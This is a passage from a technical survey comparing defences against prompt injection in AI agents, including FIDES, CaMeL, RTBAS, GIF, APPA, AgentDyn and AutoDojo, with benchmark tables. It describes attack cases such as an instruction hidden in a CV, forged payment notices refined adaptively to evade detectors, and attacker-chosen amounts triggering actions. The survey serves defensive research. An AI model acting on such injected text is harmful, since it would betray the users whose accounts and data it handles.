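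AgentDojo's automatic checks still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and rejected them. One check, for example, records a success when the agent requests a tool, even if a policy then blocks the call. They also excluded attacks that added an event with no participants to the user's calendar. Their policies allow this because it leaks nothing, though a user might consider it a minor but successful attack.

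A more serious limitation is how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and treated the rest as trusted. The labels therefore fit the attacks in the test, but real attackers would not limit themselves to the same fields. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions but showed the planner their amounts, and the planner changed the password because one amount was large. The policy allowed this because it treated amounts as trusted, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

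The same labelling method was also stricter than necessary in places. It labelled every email body untrusted, even messages from colleagues, whose origin a company could verify. More careful labels might therefore have blocked fewer legitimate tasks and caught more attacks.

### What it costs to check arguments too

A separate design gives some idea of how much less useful stricter policies might make an agent. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent whose planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan and rejects the whole plan if any argument is less trusted than its tool requires.

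On AgentDojo, turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed with the model GPT-5.4-nano from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about 53% of all runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. Successful attacks fell from four to none, out of 949 attempts.

The test probably understates the benefit of the checks, although they look like a poor trade-off here. Argument checks guard against false account numbers and addresses, but most of AgentDojo's attacks rely on instructions to the agent, which a fixed plan already stops it from following.

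SPA requires every argument, including the body of a message, to be trusted enough for the tool, while the tested version of FIDES did not check whether arguments were trusted. Neither test measures a policy that requires trust only for the arguments where it matters most, such as the recipient of an email or payment. Girrens and Wang list setting requirements for individual arguments as one way a future system could recover lost tasks.

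### Eight points better or 34 points worse

Costa and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same policies. The averages in the table support this, at 50.0% for FIDES and 41.9% for the basic planner. But the undefended agent averages 84.3%, about 34 points more than FIDES.

Both comparisons are correct. Someone who has already decided to enforce these policies gains about eight points by also hiding untrusted data. A user whose agent is undefended would give up about 34 points to stop the attacks. The argument over whether security makes agents less useful is mainly about that 34-point loss.

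Part of that loss occurs even when no actions are blocked. Without policies, FIDES already scores about 24 points below the undefended agent, because GPT-4o often mishandles variables and the quarantined model. Turning the policies on lowers the score by only 11 more points.

With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the proportions are reversed:

| Average over the four suites | GPT-4o | o1 |
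|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with policies | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Loss from hiding data | 24 points | 6 points |
| Further loss from policies | 11 points | 17 points |

This is the source of the often quoted figure that FIDES reduces usefulness by only 6.3%. The figure compares FIDES with the undefended agent, using o1 and with policy checks switched off. It is a fair measure of how well o1 works with variables, but without the policy checks FIDES doesn't guarantee protection against prompt injection. With the checks on, the loss is about 23 points.

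The results also depend on the averaging method. A simple average gives the 16 banking tasks together the same weight as the 40 workspace tasks. If every task counts equally, FIDES with GPT-4o is about 30 points behind the undefended agent and 11 ahead of the basic planner with policies.

Even the undefended agent's score varies between tests. When Kolluri and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026, their undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with about 82% in the original tests, counting every task equally. FIDES scored about the same both times, so its loss shrank to 22 points mostly because the baseline did worse. With the newer GPT-5, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks, about 15 points less than the undefended agent (72.3%) and 14 points more than the basic planner with policies (43.4%).

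Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the undefended agent is an unfair baseline. FIDES had to finish every task in these tests without human help, whereas many real agents without such protection ask for approval before they do anything consequential. The researchers also note that FIDES's planner isn't given the policies it has to satisfy, so it sometimes breaks one when it could have completed the task without doing so, and their own design, Prudentia, gives the planner those policies.

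## How restrictive labels spread

Label creep gets worse the longer an agent works, because anything the agent has read can later block an unrelated action.

### A room booking that fails

Suppose a support engineer asks an agent, in one message, to read a bug report on the company's public issue tracker, check whether the customer who filed it pays for support, write a short summary, and book the usual room for Friday's team meeting. The agent is an ordinary tool loop with labels added and follows FIDES's rule that consequential tool calls need a trusted context.

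| Step | Context label after the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the engineer's request | Trusted, public | |
| 2. Open the bug report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| 3. Look up the customer's contract | Untrusted, secret | Allowed, because it changes nothing |
| 4. Show the engineer a summary | Untrusted, secret | Allowed, because the engineer may read both sources |
| 5. Book the room | Untrusted, secret | Blocked |

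The engineer supplied the room and the day, which are all the booking needs. But the booking request gets the label of everything in the conversation. Costa and colleagues describe this method as sound but possibly "overly conservative". The same policy would have allowed the booking if the agent had made it first.

FIDES's variables would prevent the problem only if the planner could decide what to look up without reading the report.

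### Why the old remedy doesn't carry over

Label creep is much older than language models. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes it in early secure systems, which labelled data while programs ran. The US Department of Defense prescribed this approach, but label creep made such systems "too restrictive to be generally useful".

Those systems couldn't safely lower a label because of implicit flows, the indirect leaks that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes misses. Software that monitors a single run can track only the branch the program took, so once the program has tested a secret, it is safest to treat everything afterwards as secret.

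A compiler can do better because it examines the program before it runs. It can confirm that neither branch changes anything public, then restore the earlier label where the branches rejoin.

A language model has no such branches for a compiler to inspect. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RTBAS* that any data in the conversation could in theory influence the next tool call, so the software has to treat the call as influenced by all of it.

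For a single call, it is usually right to assume that an input affects the output. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied calls to language models in open-source programs and found that only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. In a long task, though, one unnecessary label can restrict every later step.

### Dividing the work among several agents

One way to contain a label is to split a task among agents so that only some of them read the restricted data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how well this can work. Their simulation used no language model, which let them run over 9,000 abstract tasks.

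Each task consists of 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulation assigns the calls to agents and marks some as sensitive. An agent acquires a high label when it makes a sensitive call or receives labelled data, even if only to pass it on to another agent. It then keeps the label, because the simulation has no declassification.

Gregory and colleagues define utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one. To find out how much of this loss the layout causes, they compare each layout with an ideal one that links two agents directly if one needs the other's result, and has no other links. They count any loss beyond the ideal layout's as avoidable.

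Avoidable loss grew with the number of tool calls in a task and also depended on how many intermediaries the data passed through. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, it was about five percentage points when messages went through a central orchestrator and three when the agents formed a ring. It disappeared when every agent could contact every other directly. Across nine layouts, utility loss tended to fall as density, the share of possible links that exist, rose (rank correlation −0.96).

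Using more agents reduced the loss, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent. But more agents also means more links to monitor. Connecting five agents directly to one another takes 10 links, while connecting 20 takes 190.

No layout removed the loss entirely, partly because the researchers counted every sensitive call as lost, even if it was exactly what the user wanted. If 10 of a task's 20 calls are sensitive, the loss can't fall below 50%. Without declassification, any call that uses a sensitive result must also count as lost.

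The simulation shows how layout affects the spread of labels, but not how many real tasks would fail. A call made under a high label fails only if a policy forbids it, and many policies would let an agent send confidential data to a colleague who is already allowed to read it. The simulation also samples different orders for the calls, whereas a capable planner might choose to book the room before opening the bug report.

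### Dropping labels that did not matter

If the bug report didn't influence the room booking, the booking doesn't need the report's label. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test for such influence.

In the example, the model would first write the booking request from the full conversation. The system would then measure how likely the model would be to write the same request from the trusted text alone. With *U* as a score for how well a context predicts the request, the system may drop the untrusted text if

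*U*(full context) − *U*(trusted text only) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the designer sets. The system would then run the model again on the trusted text alone and use the new request, which would count as trusted. This second run matters for security, because the model writes the final request without seeing the bug report.

In tests on agent conversations, the method assigned a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. Across all datasets, it found the exact label at least 75% of the time. It can miss a permissive label because its search assumes that adding documents never makes the model's answer worse, which isn't always true. Missing one makes the agent less useful but doesn't reduce its security.

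The extra model runs take time and cost money. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the method needs 16 to 64 additional model calls with four to six levels of label. They also note that it labels a response but doesn't specify how the labels should carry over to later tool calls.

Before the model chooses its next call, their own system, RTBAS, uses a screener to pick out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant. The system joins the labels of those parts, removes everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one, and lets the model choose a call using what remains. If the call would still break a policy, the system asks the user. For the room booking, a good screener would select only the engineer's request, so the system would remove the bug report and the booking would go through.

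Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a language model to judge relevance. The other, a small neural network, classified 81% of its test examples correctly using attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output.

The screener's accuracy is low, but security doesn't depend on it. If the screener misses relevant untrusted text, the system hides that text from the model, which may then lack information it needs. If the screener selects too much, the user gets unnecessary questions.

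On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped all the attacks that would have violated its policies, and the number of tasks it completed under attack fell by less than 2%. These results are far better than those for FIDES, but the two are hard to compare because FIDES was tested without a user to ask.

### Measuring how much flows

An input can also affect an output slightly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing hard labels with soft ones, which would record how much information an output carries about each source.

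Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, provide such a measure. GIF slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how far the model's predictions for the next token move. If they barely move, little information has flowed from the passage. Near the actual prompt, GIF treats the model as a noisy linear channel, for which the information transmitted is

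½ log det(*I* + τ*AA*ᵀ)

Here *A* describes how strongly changes in the passage affect the output, τ sets the size of the changes, and *I* is the identity matrix.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants and should recommend only those with five years' experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript hides an instruction in their CV telling the agent to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. A policy could reject the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it more than the criteria did.

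Štorek and colleagues report that GIF caught almost all the harmful flows in their tests. When GIF selected passages for a small model to judge, the results matched or beat those of GPT-5.5 working alone, at up to 81 times lower cost. They also have a computer-checked proof that GIF's figure is an upper bound on the information flow, but the proof covers only small changes to the given prompt.

This limitation matters when the model is confident. Suppose an email makes it obvious that the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". The email has determined the answer, but GIF measures almost no flow because a small change to the email would hardly affect the model's prediction. Xu and colleagues show that measures of this type shrink towards zero as the model approaches certainty. Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, left less than 1% of the probability for any alternative in about a fifth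 of its outputs.

Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input. On the most confident outputs, it scored 90.9–96.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while GIF scored 62.5–75.3. They implemented GIF themselves for this comparison, but they tested both the original and a stronger, adapted version.

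They also measured label creep directly, in recorded AgentDojo runs of an agent under attack. On average across runs, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real flows. The next best method removed 38.3%, and the other six, including GIF and RTBAS's attention measure, removed at most 15.7%. Under a policy like FIDES's, none of the 34 tool calls that served an attacker got through.

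Half the unnecessary labels remained, however, and the test counted labels rather than completed tasks. Sightline's misses, at 3.9%, are also more serious than mistakes by RTBAS's screener, because Sightline doesn't run the model again without the input it has ruled out. A missed flow therefore leaves tainted data with a clean label. Designers can choose the average miss rate in advance, but it holds only if later inputs resemble the ones they used to set it, and an attacker can write text that doesn't.

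### Checking what the agent is about to send

Another approach is to keep the strict labels and check the message just before it is sent. In Microsoft's sales example, such a check could allow a reply that tells Marco only that Alex will be in touch next week.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, a design in which ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. The code allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to banned ones. For anyone else, it gives a separate language model the relevant protected records and the proposed message, and that model must output SAFE or BLOCKED. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't persuade it with a story told to the agent.

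In one attack, an outsider shares a page containing true and false statements about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the outsider can infer that the remaining statements are true. This attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from a live agent connected to Gmail and the note-taking service Notion when the agent used an existing defence, and none when it used FLOWSEAL.

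Across all tests, between 0 and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences. The loss is small, but the security proof does not cover mistakes by the checker, which is itself a language model.

Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so their results don't show whether FLOWSEAL would protect a hijacked agent. The checker reads the proposed message, which a hijacked agent could write to mislead the checker. FLOWSEAL also protects only secrets, so it wouldn't help with the room booking, which failed because the context was untrusted.

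### Reading in a temporary branch

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) keep the strict join rule but give a blocked agent several ways to continue. They prove that in their system, reading more data can never unblock a call that needs a more trusted context or a wider set of permitted readers. APPA therefore tells the agent which other remedies are available.

The main remedy for untrusted text is a temporary branch. Before opening the bug report, the support agent would copy its conversation and specify what the copy may send back, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component name, each from a limited set of values. It would then open the report only in the copy, which takes on the "untrusted" label. The system checks the format of the values, returns them to the main conversation and discards the copy. The main conversation never contains the report's text,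 so its label can stay "trusted" and the room booking can go ahead.

This resembles the short answers that FIDES accepts from its quarantined model, except that an ordinary agent can create a branch whenever it needs one. The risk is similar, since hostile text can still make the branch return the wrong severity level. APPA treats the returned values as trusted only if whoever deploys the system decided in advance to accept them.

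Other remedies apply to a single call. For example, if a refund needs a manager's approval, APPA reports the requirement and the agent can request approval. The approval covers only that exact refund and leaves the labels unchanged. Approval can come from a person, a fixed rule or another language model.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp is their own set of 20 longer office workflows. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes. The results on Bench-Corp were the strongest:

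| Configuration on Bench-Corp | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive controls | 90.0–92.5% | 30.0–39.5% |
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| Two configurations based on FIDES | 36–46% | 26–35% |

APPA loses little usefulness because it gives the agent ways to recover. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell to 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the list of remedies. Neither version allowed any attacks.

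The comparison with FIDES is less informative. The FIDES policies in this test couldn't express some of Bench-Corp's rules, such as sending a document exactly once, so little stopped attacks that broke those rules. On AgentThreatBench with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, one FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA, largely because it left the agent's memory unguarded.

Kravchenko and colleagues did not use AgentDojo because, they say, the newest models already resist its attacks, and its tasks end too soon to show whether a branch keeps the agent useful afterwards. Their own benchmark tests this, but it is small, and its workflows have clear rules that someone can write down in advance.

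### Labels that last until tomorrow

Many agents also remember things between requests, so a label may have to last longer than a conversation. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice. If an attacker wrote the account number, it is still just as dangerous on Tuesday.

The SPA design stores each result with its label. On Tuesday, the planner receives only a description of the saved invoice, and the label applies again when the plan retrieves the contents. The label stays with the saved item instead of the agent, so Tuesday's planning starts with a clean context.

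To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When a later request needed a result saved by an earlier one, the agent retrieved it almost as often with label checks (89.9%) as without them (95.4%). But the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3% and rejected about 45% of all runs. They added little security in this test, where successful attacks were already rare and fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

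The main cause of these rejections, as in the single-request test, was the strict requirement for trusted arguments. Label creep through a shared context can't explain most of them, because an SPA plan specifies which data each step uses. A room booking that uses only the engineer's words would keep its trusted label. Paying the invoice would break the requirement because the account number came from the invoice, and more precise tracking would still label that number untrusted. Girrens and Wang call this trade-off "inherent to strong integrity enforcement", though they suggest that a future system could endorse a value after an explicit check.

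## Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

An agent paying an invoice has to take the account number from the invoice, but the user has already decided that there will be a payment. With some requests, the agent has to read something to find out what actions to take. In one AgentDojo task, Alice asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, which is on a web page. In another, the agent has to follow the instructions in a file of notices from a landlord.

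An agent can't tell from the wording of such an instruction whether it is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is only part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

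### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose a system never lets untrusted data influence which tools the agent calls, and treats Alice's web page as untrusted. One version of her list might require inviting a new colleague, while another might require messaging the whole team. The agent has to make the same tool calls for both versions, so it will get at least one wrong. If its calls did depend on the list, anyone who can edit the page could change them. The system therefore can't reliably finish the task without asking Alice.

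Costa and colleagues give a definition that makes this argument precise. They describe a task by the user's request, the available tools and the set *D* of all states the user's data might be in. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. A task is data independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

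This means that at least one sequence works for every possible state of the data. If there is none, the task is data dependent.

Sending the top three emails to a colleague on Slack is data independent. The planner can pass the emails along in a variable, so the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting is data dependent, because the calls needed depend on whether there is a request.

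If a rule bars untrusted data from having any influence on an agent's actions, the agent must take the same sequence of actions whatever that data contains. When a task requires different actions depending on the untrusted data, no single sequence works in every case. No system, however capable its model, can then obey the rule and always complete the task without help. But this argument doesn't show how common these tasks are, or that a secure agent needs such a strict rule.

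### Twenty tasks, six or four

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that need only tools and variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model to read something, and 20 that are data dependent. The data-dependent tasks include 7 of the 16 in the banking suite and 9 of the 21 in the Slack suite, but only 2 of the 40 in the workspace suite and 2 of the 20 in the travel suite.

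The six tasks that Li and colleagues counted require "dynamic planning", which means that some of the right actions become apparent only after the agent has started work. Paying the bill in a named file doesn't count, because an agent can predict from the request that it will read the file and then send money.

The two definitions differ on tasks with foreseeable alternatives. The meeting request is data dependent because no single sequence of calls handles it, but a planner can see both possibilities in advance and write a program with an "if" statement. Tasks like this probably account for much of the gap between 6 and 20, though Li and colleagues describe dynamic planning only informally.

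*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves undecided. A request can specify everything, name the action but leave details such as the amount for the agent to look up, or let what the agent reads determine the action itself. The paper calls the last kind "action-open" and counts 4 among the 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks. Alice's to-do list and the landlord's notices are both action-open. The case that security inherently makes agents less useful is strongest for these tasks, because a planner lacks the information to decide which branches to write.

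### AgentDyn's sixty tasks

Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark entirely from tasks that require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks by hand, in three suites of 20 covering shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. They paired each task with every attacker goal in its suite. With 28 goals across the three suites, this gives 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo.

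Every task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must encounter. For example, a shop may refuse an order until the agent enters a one-time code the shop has just emailed. The agent then has to search the inbox, even though the user's request didn't mention email. Other tasks involve invitation links, web forms and conflicting versions of a program's code.

AgentDyn also puts its attacks in more plausible places. It inserts hostile text into an advertisement on a page, which an outsider could buy, whereas AgentDojo inserts it into the body of Dora's personal website, although Dora has no reason to attack anyone.

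Li and colleagues tested ten defences:

- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and spotlighting marks tool results as untrusted.
- ProtectAI, PIGuard and PromptGuard2 are small models that detect injections and remove them.
- Meta SecAlign is a version of the model Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions.
- Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools at the start.
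- CaMeL writes a whole program in advance.
- Progent sets tool permissions and updates them during the task.
- DRIFT makes a plan in advance and then checks whether each departure from it is acceptable.

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and the second is the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
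|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 37.8 | 51.7 / 20.6 | 60.0 / 11.9 | 10.0 / 11.9 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3 / 31.2 | 51.7 / 23.9 | 56.7 / 11.3 | 5.0 / 10.0 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 / 27.6 | 58.3 / 16.9 | 58.3 / 3.8 | 10.0 / 14.9 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 / 0.9 | 1.7 / 0.7 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 / 1.7 | 11.7 / 1.8 | 11.7 / 1.3 | 3.3 / 0.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0 / 27.2 | 58.3 / 14.5 | 56.7 / 8.2 | 8.3 / 11.1 |
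| Meta SecAlign | – | – | – | 55.0 / 9.0 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 2.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 / 1.7 | 25.0 / 1.6 | 13.3 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.5 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 3.1 | 11.7 / 5.9 |

Defences that decide in advance what the agent may do stopped it from completing many tasks. Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but turned out to be necessary. Progent made mistakes in assigning permissions among so many tools, and these accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT did best of this group because it can accept departures from its plan. With the three stronger models, the agent using DRIFT completed 56% to 71% as many tasks as the undefended agent.

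Injection detectors can have the same problem as isolation. ProtectAI and PIGuard don't restrict the agent's tools, yet they left it almost useless because they mistook helpful instructions for attacks. PromptGuard2 did little harm when there was no attack. But it discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection, so GPT-4o's task completion rate fell to 20.8% under attack.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance in the table, and Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical defence. But training gives no guarantee, and attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded more than four times as often here as on AgentDojo (9.0% against 1.9%).

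### What CaMeL's zero means

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't adapt to open-ended tasks.

That explanation is plausible, but the zero doesn't show that all 60 tasks are impossible for a secure design. Ma and colleagues also classified AgentDyn's tasks and found only 12 action-open. In another 30, the user names the action but leaves some details open, and in the remaining 18, the user specifies everything. One of the fully specified tasks is to change a shopping password to "NewPassword". It is difficult because the shop requires a one-time code, which a planner could anticipate if it knew how the shop worked.

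How CaMeL was set up may also have contributed. It needs policies written for each set of tools, and Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn because of the work this would take.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The attacks in the main AgentDyn test all use one well-known template, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is weak against the latest models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks and fell for 0.9% of the attacks. With DRIFT it completed 28.3%. Because so few attacks succeeded without a defence, DRIFT could add little security in this test to make up for the lost tasks.

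Ma and colleagues' system, AutoDojo, searches for more effective injections. It plants an injection, counts how many of the user's tasks it hijacks, and has a language model work out why earlier attempts succeeded or failed and write a new version. It does this six times, with no information about which defence the agent uses. Against PIGuard on AgentDojo, its revisions produced a forged payment notice that looked like part of a bill and contained no obvious command. Attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0%.

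They then ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn's tasks with two models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack success rates for the fixed template and the adaptive attack, in that order.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | GPT-4o-mini: attacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 51.1 → 59.1 | 36.7 | 52.0 → 50.5 |
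| PIGuard | 25.0 | 6.6 → 14.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 → 13.4 |
| DataFilter | 41.7 | 21.4 → 36.6 | 33.3 | 26.4 → 32.3 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 15.2 → 12.7 | 1.7 | 7.1 → 4.1 |
| DRIFT | 18.3 | 3.6 → 7.7 | 18.3 | 2.9 → 5.9 |
| ROPE | 43.3 | 2.1 → 2.9 | 25.0 | 1.6 → 0.7 |

DataFilter is a language model that rewrites tool results to remove injected instructions. ROPE lets the agent change its plan but checks where sensitive arguments came from. For example, it blocks a payment if the recipient came from untrusted content rather than the user.

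The ROPE results are the best evidence here that a design can limit attacks without giving up open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 26 of the 60 tasks with ROPE, two fewer than without it, and ROPE stopped nearly all the attacks. The loss was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at seven tasks out of 22. Under the adaptive attack, that model completed 12.3% of tasks with ROPE and 30.2% without it.

ROPE's guarantee is narrower than control-flow integrity, though, because untrusted text can still prompt the agent to act as long as the sensitive values come from the user. Four researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

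AutoDojo also shows that open-ended requests are especially dangerous. An agent that is already looking for instructions is easier to attack. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases when the task left the action open, 63.9% when it left only details open, and 43.3% when the user had specified everything.

Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at 11% or less for all three kinds of AgentDojo task. Ma and colleagues explain that on many action-open tasks, these designs permit only tools that read data. This prevents the attacker from changing anything, but the agent also can't do most of what might be on Alice's list.

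### A low score with a different cause

Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They took the 40 workspace tasks from AgentDojo, chose one attack for each, and had another model rewrite the attacks to be subtler. Each new attack concerned the same topic as the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and was designed to change the content of an action rather than add a new action.

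The original attacks all failed, even against the undefended agent. The new ones succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and in 2.5% (one case out of 40) with CaMeL. But the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks while under attack. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections, the agent completed 90% of the tasks, and 7.5% of the attacks succeeded.

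Data dependence is unlikely to explain most of CaMeL's 29 failures, so its low score is weak support for the argument that security inherently makes agents less useful. Costa and colleagues count only 2 of the 40 original workspace tasks as data dependent. The new set may contain a few more, because the rewriting could alter the user's request as well as the attack. CaMeL's policies or its difficulty with unfamiliar tool results are more likely causes of the failures, and better engineering could address both.

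The test also shows that a perfect score against familiar attacks can be weak evidence of security. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the attack is hidden from the user. Of the 144 possible combinations of answers for two properties, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks.

### Getting around the strict rule

A system can complete some data-dependent tasks by letting untrusted data have a small, controlled influence. For the one-time code, a planner might include these lines in its program:

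```python
order = check_out(cart)
if ask_quarantined_model("Does the shop want a one-time code?",
                         order, answer_type=bool):
    message = latest_email(sender=shop_address)
    code = ask_quarantined_model("Find the code", message,
                                 answer_type=SixDigits)
    order = submit_code(code)
```

This combines a branch with two bounded answers. An attacker who controls part of the shop's page could trigger an unnecessary search of the inbox or prevent a necessary one. But the code can go only to the shop, and the attacker can't add a call that sends it elsewhere.

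However, the plan has to include the branch from the start. A description of the shop's tools could mention the code, just as documentation for a code repository could explain what to do about conflicting versions. A fixed program would still fail when it met an obstacle the planner hadn't anticipated. FIDES, which plans one step at a time, could handle more of these obstacles, but neither Costa and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how many more tasks agents can complete with bounded answers.

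Neither method works for Alice's to-do list. A planner could have the quarantined model choose a tool for each item, but then anyone who can edit the list can also choose the tools. AgentDyn tasks offer about 33 tools on average, so each choice carries only about five bits of information, but one of those tools might delete files or transfer money. The loop that CaMeL's planner wrote for the landlord's notices had the same weakness.

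Endorsement avoids the problem by changing what counts as trusted. If Alice is the only person who can edit her list, the system can reasonably treat it as an extension of her request, and the inherent-cost argument no longer applies. But if colleagues can add items, her endorsement gives them control of the agent. She may also endorse the list without knowing what is on it today. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent exploited this weakness.

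A system can also trust a source for only one purpose. AgentDyn includes real identifiers such as GitHub's official email address, and Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate senders. A policy could therefore accept one-time codes from that address without letting its emails start a payment.

The safest option for a shared to-do list is to show Alice the actions it calls for and ask her to approve them. She can then finish a task that the strict rule would block, although the agent has to interrupt her. Li and colleagues deliberately ruled this out in AgentDyn. They noticed that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation at unexpected steps, such as requesting a one-time code, so they instructed the agents to complete every task without asking. This makes sense in a test of unattended agents, but AgentDyn therefore can't show how many failed tasks would have succeeded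 if the agent had asked a single question.

### Are these tasks typical?

Li and colleagues wrote AgentDyn's tasks to require replanning, helpful third-party instructions and long sequences of steps, and kept only tasks with all three. They did not draw the tasks from records of what people ask agents to do, so AgentDyn does not measure how common such tasks are in real use. They describe AgentDyn as small and still far from real-world conditions.

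People regularly deal with one-time codes, invitation links and attachments, though, and an agent that stopped at each of them would be frustrating to use. AgentDojo almost certainly has too few such obstacles. Ma and colleagues go further and say that users typically leave details for the agent to work out, but they offer no usage data to support this.

AgentDyn also includes requests that a careful system arguably should question. In one GitHub task, the agent has to invite Alice to Bob's repository and then accept the invitation on her behalf, using account information stored in a file. In one shopping scenario, Alice emails her username and password and asks for a light bulb to be bought through her account. An agent that refuses loses a point on the benchmark, but many employers would want it to stop and ask.

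## Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent operates programs through the screen, as a person would. It looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and looks at the next screenshot to choose its next action. This lets it use almost any program without a special connection. But it also looks like the worst case for isolation, because the agent chooses every action after seeing a screen that may contain an attacker's text.

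### A click has no fixed meaning

A policy for an email tool can check the recipient before the message goes out, but a computer-use agent's tool call might be just `click(640, 410)`. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

Labels are also hard to apply to a screenshot, which is a single image showing a site's own buttons beside reviews, advertisements and messages from strangers. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) note in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that it contains no separate values to label. Treating the whole image as untrusted would make the agent useless, while trusting it would remove the protection.

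In a browser, *ceLLMate* (2025) enforces its policies by checking the web request that a click produces instead of the click itself. Desktop programs have no equivalent layer to check, according to Foerster and colleagues.

### A plan for a screen the planner can't see

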